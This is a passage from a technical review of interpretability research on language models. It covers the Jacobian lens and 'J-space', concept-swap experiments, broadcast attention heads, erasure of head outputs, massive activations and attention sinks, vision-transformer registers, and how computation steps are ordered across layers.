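$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The second formula replaces all layers after $\ell$ with the single matrix $J_\ell$, then applies the model's output layer to give a ranked list of words for any activation. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the formula would be the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian is computed only up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.

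Each vocabulary token $w$ also has a direction at each layer, the J-lens vector $v_w = J_\ell^{\top} u_w$, where $u_w$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the final normalisation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) notes that a small step in this direction raises the token's average score fastest. The J-lens vector for "spider" is therefore the direction that, averaged over ordinary text, most increases the model's tendency to output "spider" now or later.

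Another established method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It therefore predicts that output well but is poor at finding intermediate results. On a two-step question with the intermediate result "Mars" and the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" but produced fragments such as "vah" in layers before the 58 per cent point. In a comparison on six types of prompt with known intermediate results, the J-lens ranked those results higher than the other two lenses did on every type, though its lead over the logit lens on two-step questions was modest.

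### J-space

Because every token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, a model has more of these vectors than dimensions. Together they can span the whole residual stream, so the fact that an activation can be written as a sum of J-lens vectors carries no information. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, each with a positive weight:

$$h = \sum_{w \in S} a_w v_w + r, \qquad a_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k .$$

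J-space is the set of activations that such sums can produce with no remainder $r$. The limit $k$ on the number of vectors in a sum varies between experiments but is usually no more than 25. For any activation, the nearest point in this set is its J-space component, and $r$ is the rest. Each choice of $k$ vectors defines a cone, and J-space is the union of these cones, so it is not a subspace despite its name. The paper calls it a workspace by analogy with global workspace theory, which explains conscious access in the brain as the broadcast of information to many processes, but takes no position on whether a model has experiences.

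### Swapping spider for ant

A word on a list shows only that the lens can read it. To test whether the model uses the direction, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts and leave the rest of the activation alone. They put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, read the activation's coordinates along them, swap the two coordinates and write the difference back:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

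Here $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, separates the two coordinates even when the vectors are not orthogonal, and $\sigma$ swaps them. For example, in a three-dimensional residual stream where "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation (4.6, 0.8, 7) consists of 4 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and a third component of 7 that belongs to neither. The swap produces 1 unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant" and leaves the third component unchanged, which gives (3.4, 3.2, 7).

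This swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to the spider prompt from 8 to 6. The researchers then tried swaps on 50 questions of this kind, each with a known intermediate result, replacing it with a random one from the same category. A swap counted as a success if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top choice. Swaps succeeded in 54 per cent of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

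The J-lens vector for "ant" could also work because it contains some of the vector for "6". If so, swapping the intermediate results and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate results took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent, so the model apparently uses the animal before it has the number.

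These swaps are good evidence that the direction matters, but because they apply at every token position at once, they can't show which position the model reads it from. A model that stored "spider" only at "webs" and fetched it by attention would give the same result.

A further experiment compares J-space with everything else the model represents about a concept. For each of 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a probe direction for the intermediate result without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different words and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split this direction into a J-space component, made of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance. The researchers then swapped each part separately.

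| Part of the activation that the researchers swapped | Answers that switched to the target |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The small component did as well as the J-lens vectors, and more than twice as well as the much larger remainder. The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by changing the concept's J-space coordinates in later layers, since most of its influence disappeared when the researchers prevented that change.

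The method does favour J-space in this comparison. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length one, the averaged response is a product of three terms:

$$\|J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The term $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. The other two terms lie between 0 and 1 and measure how steady that effect is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). The lens selects directions that strongly and consistently affect the final layer, so it is unsurprising that swapping them changes the answer. This selection explains the gap between 61 and 28 per cent better than it explains the fall from 28 to 6, which depends on what happens to the concept's own coordinates in later layers.

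### One direction for many questions

If many components share a direction for a concept, replacing it with another concept's direction should work whatever the question. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts asking for France's capital, main language and continent. In each, they replaced the J-lens vector for "France" with the one for "China" in a band of middle layers. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. They extended the test to four kinds of argument (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions for each kind and twelve swaps per question.

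After the swap, the right answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. At the original strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, 34 of 96 with months and animals combined, and none with number words.

Much of this was predicted by how strongly the original concept was present in J-space before the swap, measured as the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector. Countries scored highest and number words lowest. Either the model computes with small numbers outside J-space, or it represents them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number tokens. Both explanations limit the claim of a common format.

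Replacing numbers that the model computes gave a different result. In "(4+17)*2+7=", the intermediate results appear in order from earlier to later layers. Replacing 42 with 63 made Sonnet 4.5 favour 70, which is 63 + 7, while replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. In both cases, the model applied the remaining steps to 63. Replacing 4 or 17, which are in the prompt, had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside J-space.

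A swap can change the answer without showing which part of the network computed it. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) distinguish two possibilities. One component might send an intermediate result that another combines with its own knowledge, or it might send the finished answer for the other to pass on. A standard patch gives the same output in both cases, so they designed a patch whose output differs between them. In the original text, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second text, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They transplant the message about the football's holder from the second run into the first and ask where the football is. The answer is "room" if the receiver ignores the message, "kitchen" if it passes on a finished answer, and "hospital" if it looks up Bill in its own memory.

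The main test used a language model of 6.9 million parameters whose modules can communicate only through a shared channel. The model answered "hospital", or its equivalent, in 97 per cent of 2,048 cases. But two other networks that differed only in their training data divided the work in opposite ways. Measuring accuracy, cutting the channel and standard patching could not distinguish them.

By this standard, the spider example alone is ambiguous, because the model would answer "6" whether it looked up how many legs an ant has or was given the number directly. The country swaps are less ambiguous. The same vector for "China" led to different answers in different prompts, so if it supplied the answers directly, it would have had to contain all of them.

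### How much fits into J-space

Gurnee and colleagues estimate how many concepts J-space holds at one site by reconstructing an activation from J-lens vectors, adding vectors until the next one improves the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The median count is around 25 in the middle layers. That many J-lens vectors explain at most 10 per cent of the variance of the activations beyond what random directions explain.

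J-space isn't special just because it explains a small share of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can explain an arbitrarily small or large share, because none of the three terms in their formula depends on that share.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to almost zero, but performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly dropped. Some tasks evidently don't need J-space, and a concept can be present there without the model using it.

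Several of the 25 active vectors can represent one idea, so counting them can overstate how many separate items the model holds. In a test that gives a better sense of the limit, the model read a list of 80 words separated by commas, and a word counted as present if it was among the top 25 in the lens at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any given comma, regardless of how many the model had read. One or two were present at a single layer, so part of the capacity comes from holding different words at different layers.

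Lists of related words gave a very different result. After the model had read a few animals, the lens showed nearly all the animals on the list, including those the model had not yet read, because the model was representing the category. When the list switched to colours, most of the animals disappeared from the lens output after a single colour.

Computation seems to use more of the model's capacity than just representing a concept. In another test, the model copied a sentence while instructed to concentrate on two other things. When both were concepts, 46 per cent of the tokens where one was present also had the other, close to the 53 per cent in a control that paired unrelated runs. When one was an arithmetic problem, the figure was only 9 per cent, against 29 per cent in the control.

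This store is too small to serve as the model's memory for a long text, but the words that drop out of J-space at the latest comma are still available at their own positions, where attention can retrieve them. This suggests that the two views can be combined, with directions carrying what the model is currently working with and positions keeping the rest.

### The layers where it operates

The lens gives readable results only in part of the network. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. Up to about layer 38, the lists of words it produces are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, the lens shows concepts that persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, it instead shows the token the model is about to output.

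All of this evidence comes from the lens, which could fail in early layers, where the average Jacobian has to span the most layers. The researchers also tested the boundary without the lens. They completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' embeddings, weighted $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and measured where the activation lay on the line between the two pure cases. In early layers it moved gradually with $\alpha$. From around layer 38 it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. The network appears to settle on one reading at about the depth where the lens's output becomes readable. This supports the boundary, though it can't rule out that earlier layers contain concepts in a form the lens misses.

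The band also qualifies the idea of a single shared direction. Because of the averaging, a concept's J-lens vector is the same at all positions and in all prompts, but each layer has its own vector. Within the band, the similarities among the vectors stay much the same from layer to layer, so if "spider" is close to "ant" in one layer, it is also close in the next. These similarities would be preserved even if the whole set of vectors rotated between layers. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, the geometries of language and vision models, which share no residual stream, also match approximately up to a rotation. Similar geometry therefore doesn't guarantee that a component in layer 80 can read what layer 40 wrote. The stronger evidence for that comes from the weights.

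### Components that read and copy the directions

If J-space is a common format, feed-forward blocks should respond strongly to it. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into each block and compared the size of the outputs with those for random directions. J-lens vectors produced outputs about as large as random directions did before the band, and up to roughly ten times as large inside it. Directions that individual neurons in the previous layer write to produced outputs about as large as those for random directions throughout. Each direction was tested in isolation, so the response in a real prompt may differ. The amplification is also partly a consequence of the method, since the lens selects directions whose effects grow on the way to the output.

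The researchers repeated the measurement with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break activations down into a large dictionary of directions without reference to the output vocabulary. Features that lie close to a few J-lens vectors got the strongest response. In the early part of the band, the best-aligned features got a stronger response than the J-lens vectors themselves. They take this as a sign that the J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses.

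Many individual neurons show the same preference for reading from J-space directions. The researchers divided autoencoder features into six equal groups by how closely they align with J-space, then matched each neuron's input weights to the most similar feature. By chance, each group would get about 17 per cent of the neurons. Early in the band, the best-aligned group got up to 42 per cent and the least-aligned group got 6 per cent.

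Attention moves J-space content between positions. The researchers used the value and output matrices of every head in the band to calculate how much the head amplifies J-lens vectors and whether each vector remains recognisable afterwards. They call heads in the top 1 per cent on both measures "broadcast heads". As a control, they rotated the whole set of J-lens vectors at random and looked for heads that copy the rotated set. These heads scored clearly lower on both measures.

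Removing the broadcast heads changed J-space more than it changed the output. In the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the top 25 words in the lens remained, compared with 86 per cent when the researchers removed random heads from the same layers. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent for the control. However, the model became much worse at naming inserted concepts. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a concept's J-lens vector while the model read a question, then asked it to name the concept. It did so in 54 per cent of cases with the broadcast heads and 9 per cent without them.

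The model in that experiment has to retrieve a concept from an earlier position, just as it retrieves a drink in the stories about Bob and Carla. The lookback experiments show how a head finds the right position by matching tags, while the research on broadcast heads shows that a few heads specialise in carrying nameable concepts, whatever position the concepts come from.

### What the J-lens cannot show

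The J-lens has vectors only for single-token concepts, so it shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, Claude wrote passages that lead up to it without using it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of these passages and contrasted them with those for other words. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed this to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not. Across 126 two-step questions, the J-lens found intermediate results less often the more tokens they had, while the template lens's success rate stayed roughly level. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes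 shows the answer too early.

A longer vocabulary doesn't help with relations between concepts. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how those concepts are related. If the lens showed "Bob", "Carla", "beer" and "coffee", it would not reveal who filled which container. To track this, a model needs something like the tags from the previous section, and a tag such as "second character" has no one-word name. Gurnee and colleagues describe J-space as a first approximation, which seems fair because it covers the contents of a computation much better than the structure that connects them.

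Averaging is another source of error. A Jacobian describes the effect of a tiny change in one context, and Ostrow and colleagues point out that the average of many Jacobians need not behave like any of them. In the four open models they tested, the average differed visibly from the individual Jacobians. Averaging over ordinary text also suppresses directions whose effect depends on context. For example, if a text begins by announcing that today is opposite day, the model must process many concepts differently from then on.

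According to the review, these errors cause more problems in interventions than in reading. Removing a J-lens vector takes out only part of the concept, and adding one also adds its errors. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a shared direction, and the 70 per cent on two-step questions may understate how often it does.

### Tests on other models

The reviewer and two collaborators, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens computed from 25 prompts. The reviewer considers the core claims replicated. They found the expected intermediate results with the lens in multilingual prompts and in prompts with typing errors, and swaps changed the multilingual answers. The layers divided less cleanly into bands than in Claude. The findings on planned rhymes and arithmetic did not replicate, possibly because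 of mistakes in the experiment or a weaker model.

The result for two-step questions, such as the spider example, is harder to interpret. Swapping the intermediate result worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might combine a general association with France with the need for a capital and reach "Paris" without first identifying "France". The J-lens vectors for "France" and "Paris" would then overlap, and swapping one would partly swap the other. In Claude, the difference in depth between the two swaps is evidence against this explanation. There is no such evidence yet for Qwen, so the best evidence that models compute with a separate intermediate result still comes from Anthropic's own models.

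Others can now check this more easily because Anthropic has released its code and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for dozens of open models. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, uses one of these lenses on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. With the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The article reproduces the readout on a small model but doesn't test whether the model uses the information the lens reads out.

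In an informal test on two versions of GPT-2, with 124 and 355 million parameters, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at identifying the model's next token in all 11 layers tested of the smaller model and in 22 of 23 in the larger one. This is consistent with the results on Claude, where the J-lens also predicts the next token less well than the logit lens. The J-lens also did worse on the tokens after that, which is harder to reconcile with its design, since it averages over later positions to capture what the model might output further on. The test did not cover unspoken results like "spider", and nobody has established how large a model must be before it stores such results in a shared format.

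## Narrow channels between components, erased content and outlier coordinates

The Jacobian lens favours directions that affect the output strongly and consistently across contexts. It can miss directions that only a few heads read or that a later layer erases. Researchers have found examples of both by studying the weights and outputs of individual attention heads. They have also found single coordinates with values thousands of times larger than the rest, which raises the question of whether models store results there.

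### Finding a channel in the weights

A head's query and key matrices combine into one matrix, $W_{QK}$, and its value and output matrices into another, $W_{OV}$. An earlier head writes through its $W_{OV}$ and can influence a later head's queries, keys or values. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* measures such a link with a composition score, which divides the size of the product of the two heads' matrices by the sizes of the matrices themselves:

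$$C = \frac{\|W_{\text{read}}\,W_{\text{write}}\|_F}{\|W_{\text{read}}\|_F\,\|W_{\text{write}}\|_F}.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads from none of the directions the earlier head writes to, and 1 if the earlier head writes to a single direction and the later head reads only from that direction.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that in GPT-2 small these scores were too noisy to pick out even pairs of heads that researchers knew to interact. Each head in this model can write to 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so a strong link along one direction gets lost among the others. They therefore used the singular value decomposition, which splits a head's matrix into 64 components that each read one direction and write one direction:

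$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

They then scored each component separately, using a circuit that earlier research had traced. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". A "mover head" in layer 9 copies a name from the prompt, and "inhibition heads" in layers 7 and 8 lower its attention to the repeated name. When paired with the mover head, one component of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average for that inhibition head's components. Deleting the highest-scoring component of a single inhibition head generally reduced the mover head's preference for "Mary" by 7 to 14 per cent.

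Merullo and colleagues tested what the channel carries by replacing an inhibition head's output with a vector along this one direction. Scaling the vector one way suppressed the first name in the prompt, and scaling it the other way suppressed the second, whatever the names were. The channel therefore carries a name's place in the order, like the ordering IDs in the stories about Bob and Carla. Swapping the channel's content between two prompts removed 97.5 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, but made the model switch to the other name in only 35 per cent of cases.

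The researchers then tested whether a channel this narrow limits what the model can do. In their Laundry List task, the prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They varied three inhibition components together and recorded which object the mover head attended to. Each object had its own region in this three-dimensional space. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

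Setting the three components to the region for the right answer raised accuracy with three objects from 64 to 86 per cent. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The researchers used the right answer to choose the region, so the gain shows that the channel can select an object, but not that the model could produce the right setting on its own. The limit is specific to a small model, since Pythia 6.9B does well with up to about ten objects.

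Several heads outside the known circuit also have components that write strongly into the narrow channel that the mover head reads. The method found no dominant component between a previous-token head and an induction head, so some connections between heads may use more dimensions.

### From one circuit to the whole model

The original method could not analyse queries and keys in models with rotary position encodings, which most recent models use. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, made this possible by applying the rotation to the token vectors first. Given one case of a head attending from one token to another, their method pairs every earlier component's output with every singular direction of the head's query-key matrix, then removes the most influential pairs until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The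 removed pairs are the signals that caused the head to attend to that token.

In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, most signals used a single direction. A language model could describe 63 per cent of them in GPT-2 small well enough to tell the relevant contexts from random ones, but only 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. When Franco and colleagues gave models the names task in several languages, the circuits for different languages shared many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

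Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated the composition score for every pair of components in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. If a writer and a reader had random orientations in a stream with $d$ dimensions, the squared score would average $1/d$. For links from one head's output to another's keys in GPT-2 small, 55 per cent of head pairs scored well above this level and 34 per cent scored well below it. In the low-scoring pairs, the first head writes in directions that the second barely reads. In Pythia, these low scores appeared only after the first thousand training steps, later than the strong links.

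The map also contains heads in the first two layers of GPT-2 small whose output many later heads read, so the network has both narrow and widely read channels. The map shows only which channels the weights permit. To test whether the model uses them, Wang fixed the outputs of a group of 30 closely linked heads at their averages. This removed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to copy a repeated random sequence, while doing the same to random groups of heads removed 1.9 per cent.

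Wang also used the map to choose two directions in the residual stream that most heads share. Deleting them removed 82 to 96 per cent of the copying ability in six models. But in Pythia-6.9B, the deletion also made the correct next token in ordinary text more than 5,000 times less probable on average, compared with about 5 times in GPT-2 small. The two directions are essential in the larger model, but the damage is too general to show that they are a channel for copying.

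### Content that later heads erase

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, tested whether later heads cancel what an earlier one has written, in a language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ is still present in a later vector $a$ with the projection ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

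For example, if a head writes (2, 0) and the stream is later (2, 5), the ratio is 4/4 = 1, so the whole output is still there. If another head then adds (−1.8, 0), the stream becomes (0.2, 5) and the ratio falls to 0.1.

The output of one head in layer 0 kept a ratio of about 1 until the end of layer 1. In layer 2, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 per cent of that output. To check that these six heads were responding to it, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the inputs to their value computations. The ratio after layer 2's attention step was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depends on the six heads reading what the earlier head wrote.

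Erasing old content makes room for new content. If layers reuse directions like this, a direction could represent one thing in layer 1 and another in layer 3, which would make it harder to search the whole grid with a single direction. However, the evidence comes from one head in one small model, and the experiments don't identify which components use the head's output before layer 2 removes it.

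Erasure also makes direct logit attribution, a common way of assigning credit, misleading. The method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix and treats the result as the component's direct contribution to each token's score. This assumes that the output reaches the last layer unchanged. If a head adds 2 to the score of "bottom" and later heads add −1.8 in response, the method gives two large contributions, although their sum is only 0.2.

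Janiak and colleagues built prompts that show the problem. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution gives the layer-0 head substantial credit. When they fed this head unrelated text, its credit stayed the same, so it could not have been using the prompt to choose "bottom". The same test considerably changed the credit given to other high-scoring heads. The logit lens shares this weakness because it also skips the later layers. Activation patching runs those layers, so its measured effect includes any erasure.

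### Massive activations

A few much larger values also appear early in the network and disappear near its end. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values of around 2,600 in the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, where the median is 0.2. They occur only in coordinates 1,415 and 2,533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

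Values that held intermediate results would have to vary with the text. Over 100 texts, the largest massive activation averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of only 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 69 per cent. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these activations, but not on their small variations between texts.

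In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Replacing the massive activations with their averages again worked almost as well as keeping the original values. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4, but from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral 7B. Some models evidently develop massive activations that contribute little to their predictions, but even where the activations are essential, they act as constants.

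### Attention sinks

These constants affect attention. A head's attention weights add up to one, so it must attend somewhere even when no earlier position is relevant. Many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, a token that attracts attention regardless of its meaning. In LLaMA2-7B, the sinks are the tokens with massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that heads read nearly the same value from these tokens for every query, which adds a nearly constant term to the heads' output. When they trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head to supply this term, it developed no massive activations.

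Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how the large values arise and why they produce sinks. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a particular direction $s$. An early feed-forward block then multiplies the squared projection onto $s$ by a large factor $\lambda$ in certain coordinates:

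$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^{\top}\tilde h)^2.$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalised input. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they grow together. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

The normalisation before each block then removes most of what distinguishes one token with massive activations from another. Suppose a vector has 4,096 numbers: two are 2,600 and 1,500, and the rest are 0.2. After rescaling to a standard length, the two large numbers are about 55 and 32, and the others are about 0.004. Without the large numbers, the others would be about 1. Later layers therefore receive almost the same vector at every such token, which makes these tokens' keys easy to recognise.

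The same process makes such a token a poor place to store a result. If a model stores summaries at punctuation marks, marks without massive activations would work better. In LLaMA2-7B, these include every full stop after the first.

Sinks and massive activations often occur together, but neither requires the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing one thing at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are.

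| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalised block outputs, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A gate on each head, controlled by the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalisation nearly eliminated the massive activations but left most of the sinks. Training only on late positions did the reverse. The gate made both rare, which suggests that sinks serve to reduce a head's output when that output would not be useful. Perplexity hardly changed, so a model can predict text about as well without either.

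The details of how massive activations arise are still disputed. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes them to the normalisation and the feed-forward weights of one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation from earlier that year fits only a few models. It finds instead that a single coordinate in the feed-forward block's input triggers the massive activations when it passes a threshold.

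### Why some coordinates are special

The preference for particular coordinates is odd because the residual stream should have no privileged basis, so each feature should be spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters. They measured kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur and equals 3 for a normal distribution. It was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

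Elhage, Lasenby and Olah next trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. The extreme values disappeared from the stream's coordinates but remained in those the layers used for computation. The model performed as well as the original, so models don't need special coordinates in the stream to work well. The researchers also ruled out layer normalisation as the cause of the extreme values and found strong evidence against rounding errors. Of the remaining possible causes, they mainly suspected Adam, the algorithm that updates most language models' weights during training.

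Adam scales the update of each weight separately. For a gradient of (3, 1), ordinary gradient descent moves along (3, 1), but Adam's first step is close to a multiple of (1, 1). In coordinates rotated so that the gradient lies along one axis, Adam would move along the gradient. The choice of coordinates therefore affects what Adam learns. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports a test in which a rotation changed the matrix that Adam learned by about a third of its size, while gradient descent gave the same result up to rounding error.

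A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. A language model with 12 million parameters developed outlier coordinates when trained with Adam but no preferred coordinates when trained with stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) presents a version of Adam that calculates its scaling in rotated coordinates to prevent outliers.

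Adam is a better explanation for why large values align with individual coordinates than for why massive activations occur. Coordinates that are large at many tokens are a separate phenomenon. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten of these in LLaMA2-7B, and neither of the two coordinates with massive activations was among them. The normalisation experiments also show that a model's design can largely prevent massive activations without changing the optimiser.

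### Spare patches in image models

In vision transformers, each token represents a small patch of an image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2 per cent of the patch vectors in a large model, DINOv2, were much longer than the rest. These longer vectors were mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch adds little to what its neighbours already show.

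Probes suggested that the model had replaced the content of these patches with information about the whole image. A probe correctly identified a patch's position for 42 per cent of ordinary vectors and 23 per cent of long ones. A probe recognised the type of aircraft in a picture with 17 per cent accuracy from a single ordinary vector and 79 per cent from a single long one. Darcet and colleagues then trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that represent no part of the image. The long vectors disappeared from the patches, and a method for locating objects without labels improved from 35 to 55 per cent on one benchmark.

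They concluded that the model uses spare patches to store and process global information, much as the small tree-searching transformer stores partial paths at positions that are no longer needed. Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed instead that registers supply constants. When they replaced every register's vector at every layer with its average over 10,000 images, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, stayed at 87.0 per cent in the largest model and changed by at most 0.2 points in three smaller ones.

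These results are compatible, because the probes tested patches in a model without registers, while the replacement test covered only classification in models with registers. Still, the replacement test is evidence against the idea that registers serve as working memory for recognising an image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to specific neurons and imitates the effect of registers by editing those neurons' activations, without retraining the model.

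## The view that layers are the steps of the computation

Within one forward pass, dependent steps must happen in order through the layers, whichever positions and directions hold their results. A stronger claim is that models spread these steps across the layers in a regular order, so that depth alone indicates how far a computation has progressed.

### Three results at three depths

The clearest case is the sum from the swap experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Claude Opus 4.5 completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, with intermediate results 21 and 42. The researchers tracked all three numbers with the J-lens at the final token, using the same 0 to 100 layer scale. The numbers rise together in the lens's ranking and separate at around layer 71, where 21 takes first place. The number 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49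 reaches the top only in the final layers.

Patching confirmed this order. To replace 21 with another value $v$, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over many prompts in which the first sum is $v$, subtracted the average over prompts in which it is 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer:

$$h_\ell \;\leftarrow\; h_\ell + \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid A+B=v] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid A+B=21].$$

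If $v$ is 30, the model should now answer 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. The patch changed the answer this way at around layer 71 and had no effect at lower or higher layers. Replacing 42 worked at around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. The failures at higher layers are the best evidence that the steps happen in order, because a new value for the first sum makes no difference once the model has doubled the old one. The patch probably fails at lower layers because the two averages don't yet differ in anything that depends on the sum.

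The model's steps differ slightly from those a person would write down. For the same sum in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others and to the output. The node for 42 receives input from both the node for 21 and a node for "doubled", so the model seems to merge "times" and "2" into one operation before applying it. When the researchers replaced "doubled" with "tripled", the answer changed to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. The graph is incomplete, since most of the influence on the output passes through unlabelled parts of the activations.

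The role of a single concept can also change with depth. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France without naming it, and the model was told to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the country described, but when told to name a different one, it failed to avoid that country about five times as often. Across 63 such items, the concept seems to inform the decision in the earlier layers and act as a candidate for the output in the later ones.

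### Recalling two facts in sequence

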